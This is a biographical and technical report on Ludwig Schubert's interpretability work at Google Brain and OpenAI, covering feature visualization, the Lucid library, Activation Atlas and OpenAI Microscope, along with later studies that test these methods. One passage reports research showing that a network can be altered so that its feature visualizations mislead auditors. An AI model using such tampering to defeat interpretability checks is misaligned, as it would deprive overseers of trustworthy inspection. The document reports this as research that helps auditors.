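# Ludwig Schubert: his career and interpretability work at Google Brain and OpenAI

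## Ludwig Schubert's career in the public record

Ludwig Schubert is an engineer and researcher who worked on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and later at OpenAI. Between 2017 and 2021 he co-wrote 15 pieces in the online journal Distill, most of them about a single image-recognition network. He was also a main author of Lucid, a software library for making pictures of what parts of a network respond to, and he contributed to OpenAI Microscope, a website that collects such pictures.

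Schubert's name usually appears in the middle of an author list. Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with this line of work, co-wrote all 15 of the Distill pieces, and Schubert is listed first on only one. The useful questions about Schubert are therefore where he worked and when, and which parts of these joint projects he did himself.

### The terms his articles rely on

An image classifier takes in a picture as numbers, namely the red, green and blue values of each pixel. It puts out a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "labrador retriever". In between are the hidden layers. Each layer is a batch of small calculations on the numbers from the layer before, and the unit that does one such calculation is a neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up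 the products, and if the total is negative it outputs zero instead. With incoming numbers a₁, a₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, and leaving aside a constant that shifts the total:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The result is the neuron's activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly to the picture. Activity in an earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

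A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights by adjusting them on a large collection of labelled photographs until the answers are mostly right. The engineers end up with a huge set of numbers that works, but they don't know how, so people often complain that neural networks are black boxes.

Networks for images usually run the same detectors at every position in the picture. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, suggest thinking of a layer's activations as a cube of numbers. Two sides of the cube correspond to positions in the image, and the third runs through the different detectors. A single cell is one neuron. A channel is a whole slice of the cube: one detector, applied everywhere. If a channel detects floppy ears, its numbers are high wherever the photograph has a floppy ear and low elsewhere. The cube contains tens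 of thousands of neurons but only hundreds of channels, which is why much of this research works with channels. (The terminology is a bit loose. Several of the articles use "neuron" for the whole channel when the position doesn't matter.)

Most of Schubert's articles study one classifier, InceptionV1, which some of them call GoogLeNet. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) explains that its layers have names like mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, running up to mixed5b. Early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones contain detectors for things like dog heads and wheels. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the researchers said they chose this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. Success on InceptionV1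 is therefore weaker evidence about other networks than if they had chosen it arbitrarily.

Distill, which Olah co-founded, published machine-learning articles with interactive diagrams. Most articles ended with an "author contributions" statement, the journal's most useful feature for a report about one co-author. *Zoom In*, for instance, lists names separately under writing, research and infrastructure. These statements are self-reported, but the people best placed to dispute them were co-authors of the same article. The journal also brought in acting editors for some of Olah's papers: Justin Gilmer for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and Phillip Isola for *Activation Atlas*.

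### From Google Brain to OpenAI

The first article credited to Schubert is *Feature Visualization* (2017), written with Olah and Alexander Mordvintsev, which works through the practical problems of generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. It lists Schubert under the Google Brain Team.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on March 6, 2018. It also appears to be Google work, since Google's research site lists it as a publication with Schubert as an author, and the authors thanked Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for the supportive environment at Google Brain. Later that month, Schubert posted a short piece of interactive code about the screen sizes of Distill's visitors. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that he had access to the journal's traffic data and helped with the website as well as writing for it.

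Schubert had moved to OpenAI by the time *Activation Atlas* came out in 2019. He and Olah wrote OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Introducing Activation Atlases*, in which they thanked their "co-authors at Google", Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson. Schubert most likely changed employers after March 2018.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) lists Schubert's affiliation as OpenAI. The paper first appeared in December 2018, but the version with that affiliation is a revision from May 2019, and authors often update their affiliations when they revise. It therefore can't show that he had already moved to OpenAI by December. No public source gives the date of the move.

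The Atari paper differs from Schubert's other publications in that most of its eleven authors worked at Uber AI Labs and it studies game-playing agents rather than image classifiers. The team gathered agents produced by seven learning algorithms, covering 55 Atari games, and released them with code for inspecting them. In an agent that plays the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, they found a neuron that responds to submarines. They also looked at the first layer of each network, where image classifiers nearly always develop crisp edge detectors. Agents trained by gradient methods sometimes had blurrier versions of these, while agents produced by evolutionary methods had less regular patterns. The team suspected that Atari graphics are too simple to require good edge detectors. Their code connects the agents to Lucid, which is probably how Schubert came to be involved.

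### The Clarity team

At OpenAI, Schubert worked in the interpretability group around Olah, which was called the Clarity team. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that Olah "leads the Clarity team at OpenAI". Olah also used the name in the contributions statement of *Zoom In*, where he credits the research and thinking of "the entire Clarity team".

The statement doesn't list the members, and no official roster has surfaced. The closest substitute is the author list of *Zoom In* (March 10, 2020), which has six people, all at OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. Carter had evidently moved from Google since *Activation Atlas*. Chelsea Voss joined the author lists later in 2020 and co-wrote all six of the 2021 articles, so she was probably a member too. Inferring anyone else's membership from co-authorship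 is risky, because the group ran its main project as an open collaboration in Distill's Slack workspace, where outsiders could take part.

That project was about circuits, which are groups of neurons, and the weights between them, that together compute something describable. *Zoom In* includes a short history of the work. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built the first tools for it. Goh extended the work and explained the mechanisms behind several neurons. Cammarata then worked on much larger circuits and rigorously studied curve detectors. Schubert analysed a different family, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. He also built infrastructure with Petrov, Carter and Cammarata.

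Dario Amodei, who watched the field develop at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, considers Olah one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Amodei is not neutral, since he runs Anthropic, which Olah co-founded after leaving OpenAI in December 2020. But the Clarity team's output fits his description, as few other groups were going through a network neuron by neuron.

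Six more articles appeared in Distill in 2021 after Olah's departure, with Olah as last author and Schubert as a co-author on each, though the group must have done a good part of that work before Olah left. OpenAI's interpretability research then turned to language models. William S, a former employee, writes in *William S's Shortform* that he refined an idea of Cammarata's into a method for having one language model write explanations of features inside language models. He then managed a team of four, whose work led to an open-source "transformer debugger", and he resigned in February 2024. The company still has an interpretability team, and Mossing leads it, according to the *Dan Mossing* profile from MATS, a research training programme. The public record does not show whether OpenAI ever formally dissolved the Clarity team or when Schubert left the company.

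### Publications

The *Schubert, Ludwig* page on ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, has 16 entries. The last column gives Schubert's position in the author list.

| Year | Title | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Feature Visualization | 3rd of 3 |
| 2018 | The Building Blocks of Interpretability | 5th of 7 |
| 2018 | Differentiable Image Parameterizations | 3rd of 4 |
| 2019 | Activation Atlas | 3rd of 5 |
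| 2019 | An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents | 8th of 11 |
| 2020 | Thread: Circuits | 6th of 9 |
| 2020 | Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits | 3rd of 6 |
| 2020 | An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1 | 3rd of 6 |
| 2020 | Curve Detectors | 4th of 6 |
| 2020 | Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks | 4th of 5 |
| 2021 | High-Low Frequency Detectors | **1st of 5** |
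| 2021 | Curve Circuits | 5th of 6 |
| 2021 | Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks | 6th of 8 |
| 2021 | Visualizing Weights | 5th of 8 |
| 2021 | Branch Specialization | 5th of 6 |
| 2021 | Weight Banding | 3rd of 6 |

All of these entries came out in Distill except the Atari paper, which appeared at the AI conference IJCAI. *Thread: Circuits* is the umbrella page for the Circuits series, so the 16 entries include only 15 articles. Eleven of the entries date from 2020 and 2021, which makes the OpenAI years look far more productive than the Google years. This is partly because Distill published the circuits research as a series of short articles.

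A list like this also undercounts an engineer's work. It leaves out Lucid and Microscope because they are not papers. Readers can learn little about what someone did from a position in the middle of an author list, at least for a group that built so much shared infrastructure.

### After 2021

The later evidence is sparse. Schubert has a profile on Observable, a site for sharing interactive code, that links to schubert.io. *Zoom In* links his name to the same address in its author block, so the profile is certainly his. It has three public notebooks, including the one on Distill's visitors. The latest, from February 2024, is about times tables and cardioids (heart-shaped curves). The profile names no employer.

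Schubert may have had a more substantial role as an organizer of GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law held in Honolulu in July 2023 alongside the machine-learning conference ICML, but this is unconfirmed. The workshop dealt mainly with intellectual property and privacy. Its organizers' page lists a Ludwig Schubert with links to a website and a Google Scholar profile, but without the biography that most of the other organizers have. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2023) lists him as a co-author whose only affiliation is "GenLaw Organizers", while nearly everyone else has a university, company or other institution. That affiliation would fit either a machine-learning researcher between jobs or someone else with the same name. The connection is plausible because the workshop was close to Schubert's field, but a biography shouldn't state it as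 fact.

### Views under his own name

There is no known talk, interview or essay in which Schubert alone sets out his views on interpretability or AI risk. Even if he is the co-author of the GenLaw report, it does not establish his views on these subjects, because it covers legal questions and its authors state that they do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The Distill articles cannot safely be read as his opinions either, because Olah wrote most of the text of *Zoom In*, Satyanarayan and Olah wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Carter wrote the majority of *Activation Atlas*.

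In the 2019 OpenAI announcement, Olah and Schubert, its only two authors, argue that understanding neural networks is a matter of safety as well as curiosity. They point out that engineers can review the paths through the code of critical ordinary software, or even verify it formally, before deploying it, and that this kind of review was much more limited for neural networks. They wanted people to be able to find unexpected faults by looking inside a network, such as a classifier's reliance on something merely correlated with the right answer, and they compared such faults to problems of fairness and bias. The results were better than they had expected and made them more optimistic that interpretability "in a strong sense" was achievable, although they made that claim only for vision models.

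## How feature visualization works and what Schubert contributed

Researchers have known since 2009 that they can make a picture of what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and changing it until the neuron's activation is high. Google's DeepDream images of 2015 came from the same idea. But the simple version of the method produces mostly noise, and by 2017 the known fixes were scattered over about ten papers and blog posts. In an article that year, Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert sorted these fixes, added an improvement of their own and applied the result to InceptionV1.

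### Making an image from noise

Feature visualization changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which changes the weights. The program first computes the gradient, a list of how much the activation would change if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly. It then nudges each value in the direction that raises the activation, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats this a few thousand times.

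The researcher first has to choose the number to push up, which is called the objective.

| Objective | What the program maximizes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One detector's activation at one position |
| Channel | One detector's activations, added up over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer, added up |
| Class logit | The network's raw score for a label |
| Class probability | The probability that the network computes from the raw scores |

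Most images in the article use the channel objective. In the notation of *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, h is the activation of channel z at position (x, y) in layer n, and the goal is:

image* = arg max Σₓ,ᵧ hₙ,ₓ,ᵧ,𝓏(image)

The last two rows of the table give different pictures. With raw scores s, the probability of label k is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all labels. The program can therefore raise the probability of "candle" by lowering the scores of the other labels, without drawing a better candle. The authors got better-looking images from the raw scores, but they thought this might be because the probability is harder to optimize.

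The main argument for feature visualization is that an image made from scratch should contain only what raises a channel's activation, so in principle it separates causes from things that merely occur alongside them. The training photographs that activate a channel most can't always do this. If they all show a dog with a tennis ball, a researcher can't tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. Other researchers later tested this argument.

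### Getting rid of the noise

If the program follows the gradient on raw pixels, it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron but never appear in photographs. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The authors did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they suspected the steps at which a network shrinks its grid of activations, because these steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

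One remedy is to blur the image at every step, but this also removes real edges. Another is to use a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike results but makes it unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the second network. The three authors mostly relied on two milder techniques.

The first is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. A fine pattern that depends on the exact position of its pixels stops working when the image moves slightly, but a shape such as a dog's snout remains recognizable.

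The second is to change what the program adjusts. An image's Fourier representation describes it as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Photographs contain much more of the broad waves, so the program stores each wave as a setting u multiplied by a fixed scale s, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. It then adjusts u instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for u is s times the ordinary gradient. Converting the step back into an image multiplies it by s again, so in plain gradient ascent each wave changes s² times as fast as it otherwise would. Fine patterns can still form, but they grow slowly because their scale is small.

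Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The authors measured these correlations in the training set and had the program adjust three uncorrelated mixtures of red, green and blue instead.

Changing the coordinates in this way is called preconditioning. It doesn't change which image is best, only the route the search takes towards it, so it is a little surprising that it helps so much. The authors couldn't tell whether it merely speeds up the search or also leads to different images. The ordinary method kept improving with many more steps, which suggests that preconditioning merely speeds up the search. But it also seemed to reduce the fine patterns when they switched off every other remedy, which suggests that it leads to different images.

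They published their settings in full. Unless they noted otherwise, each image took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program:

- padded the image by 16 pixels
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels
- scaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels
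- cropped off the padding

### One image shows one facet

The procedure normally gives a single image, and a channel may respond to several things. The authors' answer was to generate several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, the program computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in the layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j]

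An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. The table therefore reflects textures more than layout. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here "vec" means writing the table out as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. The program maximizes C along with the activation, so it looks for images that all activate the channel but in different ways.

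Unit 143 of layer mixed4a shows why this matters. The single optimized image has two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The images made with the diversity term all show fur, but some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. The photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm that it responds to fur, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

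The diversity term can also mislead by adding irrelevant details, such as eyes, to make the images differ, or by blending things that a person would keep apart. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, for example, it doesn't give clean pictures of a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball.

Some neurons, which researchers now call polysemantic, have no single theme. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The authors concluded that individual neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and they tried combining them. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations were often interpretable too, though less often than single neurons, and the authors admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful ones.

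### Schubert's part in the article

According to the contribution statement, Schubert made the diagrams for neuron addition, dataset examples and interpolation (images that gradually change from one neuron's preferred pattern to another's). He also refined the other diagrams and created the appendix. Olah drafted most of the text and made the first version of most of the interactive diagrams.

The statement's research paragraph names only Mordvintsev and Olah. It describes preconditioning as probably the article's biggest technical contribution. Mordvintsev had found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient dramatically improved the images, Olah recognized this as a change of coordinates, and they worked out the details together. Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term, which Olah refined. All the experiments used code Mordvintsev had written, which he, Olah and Schubert all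 helped turn into the Lucid library.

In Google's announcement of the article, his co-authors thanked "Ludwig Schurbert" [sic] for "incredible contributions", especially to the interactive visualizations, which fits the statement. Google's publication page is less reliable. It omits Mordvintsev and lists only Olah and Schubert as authors, which would probably lead readers to give Schubert too much credit for the method.

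The appendix may be Schubert's most useful contribution here. It shows every unit in nine layers of the network, from 3a to 5b, more than 5,000 channels in all. Readers could therefore check whether the attractive examples in the article were typical, and many were not. Layer 4c has clear detectors for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes, but from 4d onwards some units respond to several unrelated things, such as one in 4e that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. According to the notes, the images for 5b are mostly "nonsensical collages" and should be checked against diverse images and real photographs.

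### Do the images help people?

The article contains no experiment on whether people understand a network better after seeing these images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test for the hidden layers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

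A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking. When people saw only one strongly activating picture, as they often do in publications, accuracy was 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. The team also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the overview in Schubert's appendix, and found no significant difference.

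The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks handle real images, which seems right. Their test was also easy, so 82% is close to a best case. Of the two new photographs, one activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly.

The same group then tested the claim about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activate a unit and covered part of each with a grey or coloured square. They showed 323 crowdworkers two versions with the square in different places and asked which version still activated the unit more. If optimized images isolate causes, they should be especially helpful here. Accuracy was 68% with them, 66% to 67% with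 other kinds of pictures, and 60% with no reference pictures at all. Simply choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63%. A square is a crude tool, as it may not match the shape of the feature, but this is still a poor result for the method's main selling point. (Schubert appears in the acknowledgments, for explaining technical details to the team on Distill's Slack.)

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than optimized images did for every network, so the result is not peculiar to InceptionV1. On two of the networks, the team also made the choice slightly harder by using photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized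 images and dropped sharply with photographs. Neither kind of picture helps people much to predict how a unit behaves outside its extremes.

### Can the images mislead?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show unrelated pictures while its accuracy barely changes. This gives outside auditors a good reason not to rely on feature visualizations, but it is less of a worry for researchers studying a network that nobody has tampered with.

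Geirhos and colleagues' second result concerns an ordinary network, an unmodified InceptionV1. They made optimized images for its classes and compared the activations these produced in each layer with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. They conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs. This is strong evidence against trusting optimized images of whole classes, but weaker evidence about the hidden channels that Schubert and his colleagues mostly studied, because the test used only images optimized for units in the final layer.

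They also proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's activation on a new image from its most and least activating images. Someone who knows the unit's highest and lowest activations can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. This is a worst-case result. Real networks can be more predictable, and people in the experiments did beat chance. But researchers can justify confidence in the images only by checking them on the network they are studying.

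The three authors had anticipated part of this in 2017, when they wrote that feature visualization "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself and presented it as one tool among several. The next year, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* said that the earlier work had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The researchers' examples usually pair optimized images with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend this pairing, and they suggest using the images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. Schubert's later study of high-low frequency detectors also combined feature visualization with other evidence. Pairing the images with photographs is sensible, but it did not help in the 2021 occlusion test, where people who saw a mixture of the two did no better than those who saw only one kind.

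### Newer networks

The 2017 settings work well on InceptionV1 but transfer badly to other networks. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer applied the Fourier method to five newer networks and got repetitive patterns that were hard to recognize. They used CLIP, a separate image-recognition model, to identify the class in each picture. It was right for 2% to 10% of the pictures, depending on the network, compared with 65% to 71% of real photographs.

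Their alternative adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. A picture with twenty dog noses fails this test, because photographs rarely produce so many high activations at once. CLIP recognized 56% to 68% of the resulting pictures, which also did better in a study with 58 people. Part of this improvement comes from the design, since a method that copies the statistics of candle photographs ought to produce something like a candle. Copying these statistics also brings back the problem of the dog and the tennis ball, which Görgün and colleagues try to address by giving more weight to the features that matter for the chosen neuron.

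Feature visualization can also be tested where the right answer is already known. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied a similar Fourier method to a model that predicts human brain activity from video. Neuroscientists know roughly what several visual areas respond to. The optimized images showed small edges for the first visual area, face-like features for the face area and streaks resembling motion for the motion area, but only straight lines for the area that responds to places. These results are encouraging, but the researchers judged the images by eye and knew what to expect. They also replaced one of the face images in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced. The optimized face raised the face area's predicted activity about four times as much as a portrait photograph did, so even a recognizable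 image can be far from anything the model would encounter in ordinary video.

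## The tools: Lucid, Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

Much of Schubert's engineering work went into software that let other people make and browse feature visualizations. Lucid generates the images. Activation Atlas, a method for mapping a whole layer of a network, and the OpenAI Microscope website both rely on Lucid.

### Lucid

Google released Lucid in March 2018 together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and presented it as a continuation of its DeepDream work. The library grew out of Mordvintsev's code for the 2017 article. A user makes four choices and can change any of them without touching the others:

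- the model, which is the network to study
- the objective, which is the number to push up
- the parameterization, which is how the program stores the image (as pixels or as Fourier waves, for example)
- the transformations, which are the random shifts, rotations and rescalings before each step

Lucid's tutorial shows how little code a basic run needs. After the imports, it takes three lines:

```
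model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The last line makes a picture for channel 476 of layer mixed4a, with default settings for everything else. "Pre_relu" means that the program maximizes the neuron's total before negative values become zero. Otherwise, a neuron with an activation of zero on the starting noise would give the search no direction to follow. Users can also combine objectives with a plus sign, for example to make one picture for two channels.

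The tutorial prints the objective's value at the end of each run, which gives a rough idea of what the settings do:

| Channel of mixed4a | Setting | Value after 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Random shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| 476 | Padding, shifts, rescaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| 2 | Ordinary pixels and colours | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier waves and uncorrelated colours | 1,191 |

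For channel 476, the value is highest without transformations. Fine, meaningless patterns can push it up in that case, so a high value doesn't reliably indicate a good picture. For channel 2, the Fourier version gets almost 50% further in the same number of steps, which fits the idea that preconditioning speeds up the search. These are single runs from random starting points, so they only illustrate the settings and don't measure their effects.

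The contribution statement in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert as Lucid's main authors but does not specify each person's work. Schubert also helped maintain the library. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow/lucid issues and pull requests* lists a change he proposed in 2018, "New transforms". In 2020, an outside contributor, Shulk97, submitted *Fixing notebook and adding jupyter*, which offered repaired notebooks and versions that people could run on their own computers. Schubert replied about a year later, apologized, wrote that he would be happy to merge all of it, and offered to sort out a missing legal consent himself. Ecosyste.ms still lists the proposal as open, which isn't surprising given that Lucid's README describes its maintainers as volunteers with little time for technical support.

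The latest release, version 0.3.10, dates from March 19, 2021. Its release note, available through SourceForge's *Lucid* (2021), is unsigned, so it does not show that Schubert was still maintaining the library then.

### Explaining a single decision

A feature visualization can suggest that a channel responds to floppy ears, but it can't show whether floppy ears mattered when the network labelled a particular photograph "labrador retriever". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore combines the pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to an answer. If a is a neuron's activation and s is the raw score for a label, the estimate is:

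attribution = a × ∂s/∂a

The second factor is how fast the score rises with the activation. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 2, and the "labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the neuron's attribution is 2 × 0.5, or 1. The interface shows the picture for each channel beside this estimate, so users see a floppy ear and its effect on the answer instead of "neuron 538".

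The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, though it isn't. The researchers acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable, and they called their interfaces speculative. They trusted their own method most between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and thought it more consistent for high-level features near the output than for pixels.

They also had to deal with the number of neurons. Even hundreds of channels are too many to look through for one photograph, so they grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The program first flattens a layer's cube of activations into a table A, with a row for every position in the image and a column for every channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

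A ≈ W × H, with no negative entries in W or H

With six groups, for example, W has six columns that show where in the image each group is active, and H has six rows that show which channels belong to each group. Because no values can be negative, the groups can't cancel each other out. This constraint makes the approximation less accurate for a given number of groups, but in the researchers' experience the groups were more independent and meaningful. The main drawback is that the groups explain only one image, so the program has to compute new ones for each image.

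Olah wrote most of the code for attribution and NMF. Schubert worked on Lucid and built the distributed versions of the computations and the workflows that generated the article's diagrams. This was a substantial job because the diagrams needed a great many images. The ideas came mainly from Mordvintsev and Olah.

### Images that are not stored as pixels

Lucid can optimize any settings that produce an image, as long as it can compute how a small change in them changes the pixels. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues explored this in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018). In one example, Lucid adjusts the weights of a small neural network that takes a position (x, y) and returns a colour. The resulting pictures look a little like light paintings and have no fixed resolution. In another, it adjusts the texture of a 3D rabbit, rendering the rabbit from a random angle at each step.

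Most of these examples are closer to art than to interpretability, but the semi-transparent images address a real weakness of feature visualization. A picture made for one neuron fills the whole frame, and there is no way to tell which parts of it the neuron depends on. The team gave each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1 and put a new random background behind the image at every step. They also changed the objective:

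new objective = old objective × (1 − average opacity)

Making the image opaque now lowers the program's score, so the program should keep only the parts that raise the activation and let the background show through elsewhere.

Mordvintsev developed most of the techniques, including the transparent images. Schubert and Nicola Pezzotti refined the final versions and designed the interactive diagrams. Schubert was also the main author of the published notebooks, which drew on earlier code by Mordvintsev and Olah. Readers could run and change the notebooks, which probably helped others extend the idea. Nakano (2019), for example, optimized brushstrokes instead of pixels to produce "paintings" of ImageNet classes.

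### Game-playing agents

The Atari Model Zoo tested whether Lucid was useful outside image classification. The Atari-playing agents see the last four frames of a game, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so Such and colleagues had Lucid optimize four frames of that size at once. They wrote wrappers that made the agents look like ordinary Lucid models.

The results were mixed. One neuron in an agent that plays *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, seemed to respond to the lanes. In *Seaquest*, the picture for another neuron contained objects that blink from frame to frame. The real game frames that activated this neuron most showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen. But the team could not interpret some of the other pictures at all without the real frames. The paper has no contribution statement, so Schubert's share of the work is unknown.

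### Activation Atlas

NMF groups explain one photograph, and a feature visualization explains one channel. With Activation Atlas, Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents. They made one as follows:

1. They ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1.
2. For each image, they picked one random position away from the edges and recorded the activations of all the channels there. In some layers this is a list of 512 numbers.
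3. They used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges long lists of numbers on a flat map, to place similar lists near each other.
4. They drew a grid over the map and averaged all the lists in each cell.
5. They used feature visualization to turn each average into a small image.
6. They labelled each cell with the class it supports most, using the average attribution of its members.

The fifth step needs a slightly different objective, because the target is now a particular mixture of channels. If v is the average for a cell and h is the list of activations that the new image produces, the program maximizes:

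(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product h · v multiplied n times by the cosine similarity of h and v. The dot product alone can become large if a few channels are extremely active. The cosine factor also favors similar proportions across the channels of h and v.

The atlas of layer mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs and then bare ground below them. The ground gradually turns into beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people, and fruit sorted mostly by colour. Comparing layers shows how the network combines concepts. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate and both support the label "sandbar", but by mixed5b some images contain both.

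The team compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One image on the shark side looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. When the team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball". Similarly, the network seemed to use its detectors for steam locomotives to recognize the metal air tanks of scuba divers.

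Schubert did the numerical analysis that showed these were more than lucky examples. The article reports tests of ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or about half when the team could choose the best corner and size for each image. The team also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't simply covering up the original object. The results are good evidence that people can find real faults by reading an atlas. They don't show how often people will find them, because the team chose the comparisons and patches by hand and tested only one network. The team also noted that some class comparisons don't reveal such patches. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network are far more reliable.

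Schubert's other credit is for "technical help throughout". Carter did most of the experiments.

Averaging is the atlas's main weakness. If a cell contains two different kinds of activation, the image shows a blend that may not correspond to anything the network does with a real photograph. A rare feature can disappear among more common neighbours. The cell size is arbitrary, and "Activation Atlas" warns that a bad choice can hide important features. Schubert and his co-authors tried standard clustering algorithms instead, but found the images harder to interpret.

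The map can also be misleading. UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and a different algorithm or different settings can give a different layout. Similar features end up in unrelated places on the maps of two layers or two networks, so the authors considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model. An atlas also contains only what was in the sampled images. Atlases require a lot of computation, and each generally took between several minutes and several hours to make, although the authors found that 100,000 activations were often enough.

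### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020. It extends the idea of the 2017 appendix from one network to several, with images for every significant layer and neuron. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. It lists Schubert first among three main contributors, ahead of Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, with Cammarata, Goh and Olah as further contributors. This is one of Schubert's most prominent credits, although the announcement does not describe what each person did.

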